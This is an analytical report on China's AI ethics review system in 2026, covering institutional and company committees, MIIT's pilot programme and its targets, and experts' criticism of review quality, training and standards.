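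The form from one institute in Suzhou is useful evidence because it was written for AI, and a highly autonomous system can pass it without anyone asking about human control. But a single institute cannot represent Chinese universities in general.

Research institutes have also been passing the rules on to their staff. The Institute of Physics, for example, reprinted the 2026 AI Measures in *清风物语*, a staff newsletter on clean conduct, though a reprint is not evidence that anyone has applied the Measures.

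### Company committees

Far less is public about committees inside companies. Zhou, Sun and Zhou noted in 2024 that some firms outside medicine had set up a committee, but most AI firms had not. They gave no numbers, and they were writing within months of the 2023 Measures taking effect, so much may have changed since.

The paper reports that only a few drug companies had an ethics committee, although they employ many people with medical training and could easily staff one. Most relied on the hospitals that ran their clinical trials, which left it unclear who reviewed the work done before the trials. An AI company that tests software on its own servers usually has no hospital to rely on, so if it has no committee, its work may not be reviewed at all.

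Algorithm filing has since given the largest AI companies a strong reason to have a committee, but no reason to have a strict one.

Outsiders have few ways to tell the difference. Chongqing's guidance requires review rules and procedures to be public, but not individual decisions. A company could therefore publish its committee's charter and voting rules without disclosing any cases. If it did describe a case, it would probably choose one that reflected well on it.

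Companies also have complaints about the system. *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025), by the China Center for Information Industry Development, a research institute under MIIT, listed loss of control among five main ethical risks of AI. It also listed problems in practice and companies' requests among the matters needing urgent attention. The AI Measures widened the exemption from expert re-examination a year later.

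### The 2026 pilot programme

On 9 May 2026, MIIT announced a pilot to put the new measures into practice. It ran from 1 June to 30 November in provincial-level regions that host national pilot zones for AI, where the government encourages companies to develop and apply the technology. Each province could nominate one or two cities. According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026), provinces had to submit their plans by 20 May.

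MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026) described the programme as requiring companies and research institutions to review their AI work. That duty already existed under the AI Measures. The pilot's purpose was to find out how to carry it out, and it had four parts:

- Provinces were to refine their own review rules, and cities were to coordinate the departments involved.
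- Cities were to help institutions set up ethics committees and to build service centres for those without one.
- Committees, centres and expert panels were to review real AI projects and turn what they learned into technical standards.
- Cities, provinces and the ministry were to share information about risks and give early warning of them.

The targets included more than five standards, a database of cases involving ethical risk, and technical tools. Reviewers were to refer to existing guidelines on AI risk assessment and the ethics of generative AI, so committees in different cities would at least start from the same documents. Cities were also to try certifying how organisations manage AI ethics.

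The plans for service centres were cautious. Xinhua reported that the pilot would involve "exploring" their construction, a word Chinese policy had already used for them in 2022. SESEC reported that organisations without a committee would be sent to a local centre. Both reports date from the start of the programme, and neither names a centre that had opened.

SESEC reports that provincial authorities had to conduct at least three expert re-examinations during the six months, apparently three in each province. This target is the best official hint that expert re-examination of AI projects was still rare in the spring of 2026. The procedure is compulsory for every listed project, so the number of re-examinations should depend on how many such projects there are. MIIT may have set a minimum to get enough cases to learn from, because the results were to help it update the re-examination list,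 but it would hardly have needed one if panels were already busy.

Zhou, Sun and Zhou reported in 2024 that Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Jiangsu, like Sichuan, had begun to assemble teams and work on re-examination. They did not name any project these teams had examined.

The pilot was also too short to test the power to suspend a project. Committees use that power at follow-up reviews. With six months between reviews, even a listed project approved on the pilot's first day would not have needed a follow-up review until about the day the pilot ended. Only projects approved before the pilot began were certain to need one during it.

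The rewards may have influenced what cities reported. MIIT tracked the number of reviews and re-examinations each month, and regions that did well were to receive public recognition, favourable policies and funding. Cities therefore had a good reason to hold reviews, but a city that wanted to attract AI companies had much less reason to publicise that its experts had rejected two projects out of three.

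MIIT said on 26 August, nearly three months into the pilot, that it was organising AI ethics reviews and services in several cities (The Beijing News, 2026, *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*). The report gave no figures for reviews, committees or centres, and no example of a project. It set out plans for the next five years, including a database of security flaws in AI products and research on value alignment, which means making a system's aims match human values. The stated goal was for people to use AI and control it (为人所用、为人所控).

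A search for the pilot by name found nothing newer than that statement. The cities were to submit summary reports after 30 November, which may contain the first real results.

*GT Voice*, a commentary in the state newspaper *Global Times*, welcomed the pilot at its launch as a "meaningful shift" from promoting ethical norms to putting them into practice. That fairly describes the plan, but no city had yet reviewed anything under the programme.

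### How good the committees are

Chinese experts are fairly critical of the existing committees. Zhou, Sun and Zhou describe reviews of low and uneven quality, a shortage of people trained in ethics, and inspectors with no common standard. Their article is a commentary with no survey of its own, and some of its evidence is older than the rules. They cite a 2021 paper on publicly funded research for the stamping of grant proposals, and a 2023 study of research organisations in 11 provinces for the tendency to neglect follow-up reviews. Both sources describe habits that the 2023 Measures were meant to change, so they cannot show whether the Measures worked.

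Zhao Jingwu (2025), a legal scholar at Beihang University, argues in *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构* that ethics review in China has become a formality and often exists only on paper. Liu Junrong of Guangzhou Medical University said in August 2026 that ethics committees' abilities vary widely between institutions. The comment appears in Zhang Fan's *AI与伦理* (2026), a collection of interviews in a science newspaper.

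Liu's remark was about medicine, where committees have had the most practice. It is more worrying for AI, because a new committee at a software company is unlikely to be better than an established one at a hospital. For example, he said that no committee has members who understand every new technique, from stem cells to brain-computer interfaces. He thinks a committee without the right specialist must at least hire an independent consultant. The rules for an ordinary AI review allow this but do not require it.

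Liu also explains why committees should be careful about accepting each other's approvals. A leading hospital may be able to manage the risks of a treatment that would be dangerous in a less experienced one. He suggests that, for risky procedures, at least two members of the second hospital's committee should check the plan. The argument also applies to human control of AI. A control system that is safe in a chemical plant with three experienced operators on every shift may be unsafe in one with a single trainee.

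Zhao instead thinks reviews are weak because nobody has settled what AI ethics review is for, which leaves its scope, standards and procedure vague. He would make review committees compulsory only for research in sensitive areas. Officials would then consider the committee's conclusion together with a security risk assessment when deciding how to treat a system. This has a clear advantage for checking whether people can stop a machine, because engineers could test the stop function while the committee concentrated on who should be allowed to use it.

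Another gap is that some projects never reach the experts, which better committees would not fix. Zhou, Sun and Zhou think it unrealistic to rely on researchers and institutions to report listed projects themselves. Researchers avoid review, sometimes unintentionally, and poorly managed institutions report late or not at all.

### Service centres, training and standards

Officials are responding to these weaknesses by building up the system. Xinhua's account of the pilot lists service centres, training materials, regular ethics courses, technical standards and a national network to monitor ethical risks. Service centres should help most with the shortage of skilled reviewers, because small companies can share the centres.

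Training is less promising by itself, as China has tried it before. From June to December 2022, MOST (科技部) and three other national bodies ran voluntary online courses for officials, research managers and members of ethics committees. The courses also covered how to evaluate research results. Four years later, experts were still complaining about uneven committees. The courses were general and came before the review measures, so this does not prove that they failed. But new courses would have to be much more specific, for example by teaching committee members what to ask an engineer when they have to judge a robot's emergency stop.

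Standards could supply some of those questions. MIIT said in August that China had developed nearly 200 key standards for AI, but that figure covers the whole field and doesn't indicate how many would help an ethics committee. The handful planned for the pilot, on risk assessment and on setting up committees, are closer to what reviewers need, although a standard on setting up committees can make them more alike without making them better at judging AI systems.

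AI may take over some routine review work. Liu Yao, who manages research at a hospital of the University of Science and Technology of China, said in the same collection of interviews that AI agents can check whether an application is complete and consistent. If the research plan mentions 20 patients and the consent form mentions 200, the software can flag the difference before anyone on the committee reads the file. He wants people to keep making the decisions to approve, change or suspend a project. Committee members reviewing an AI project could usefully spend the time saved watching an operator try to stop the system.

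The pilot's database of risk cases could be more useful than any of these if it includes projects that committees rejected or sent back. A committee in one city could then see, for example, that another had rejected a project to build a robot without a manual stop, and why.
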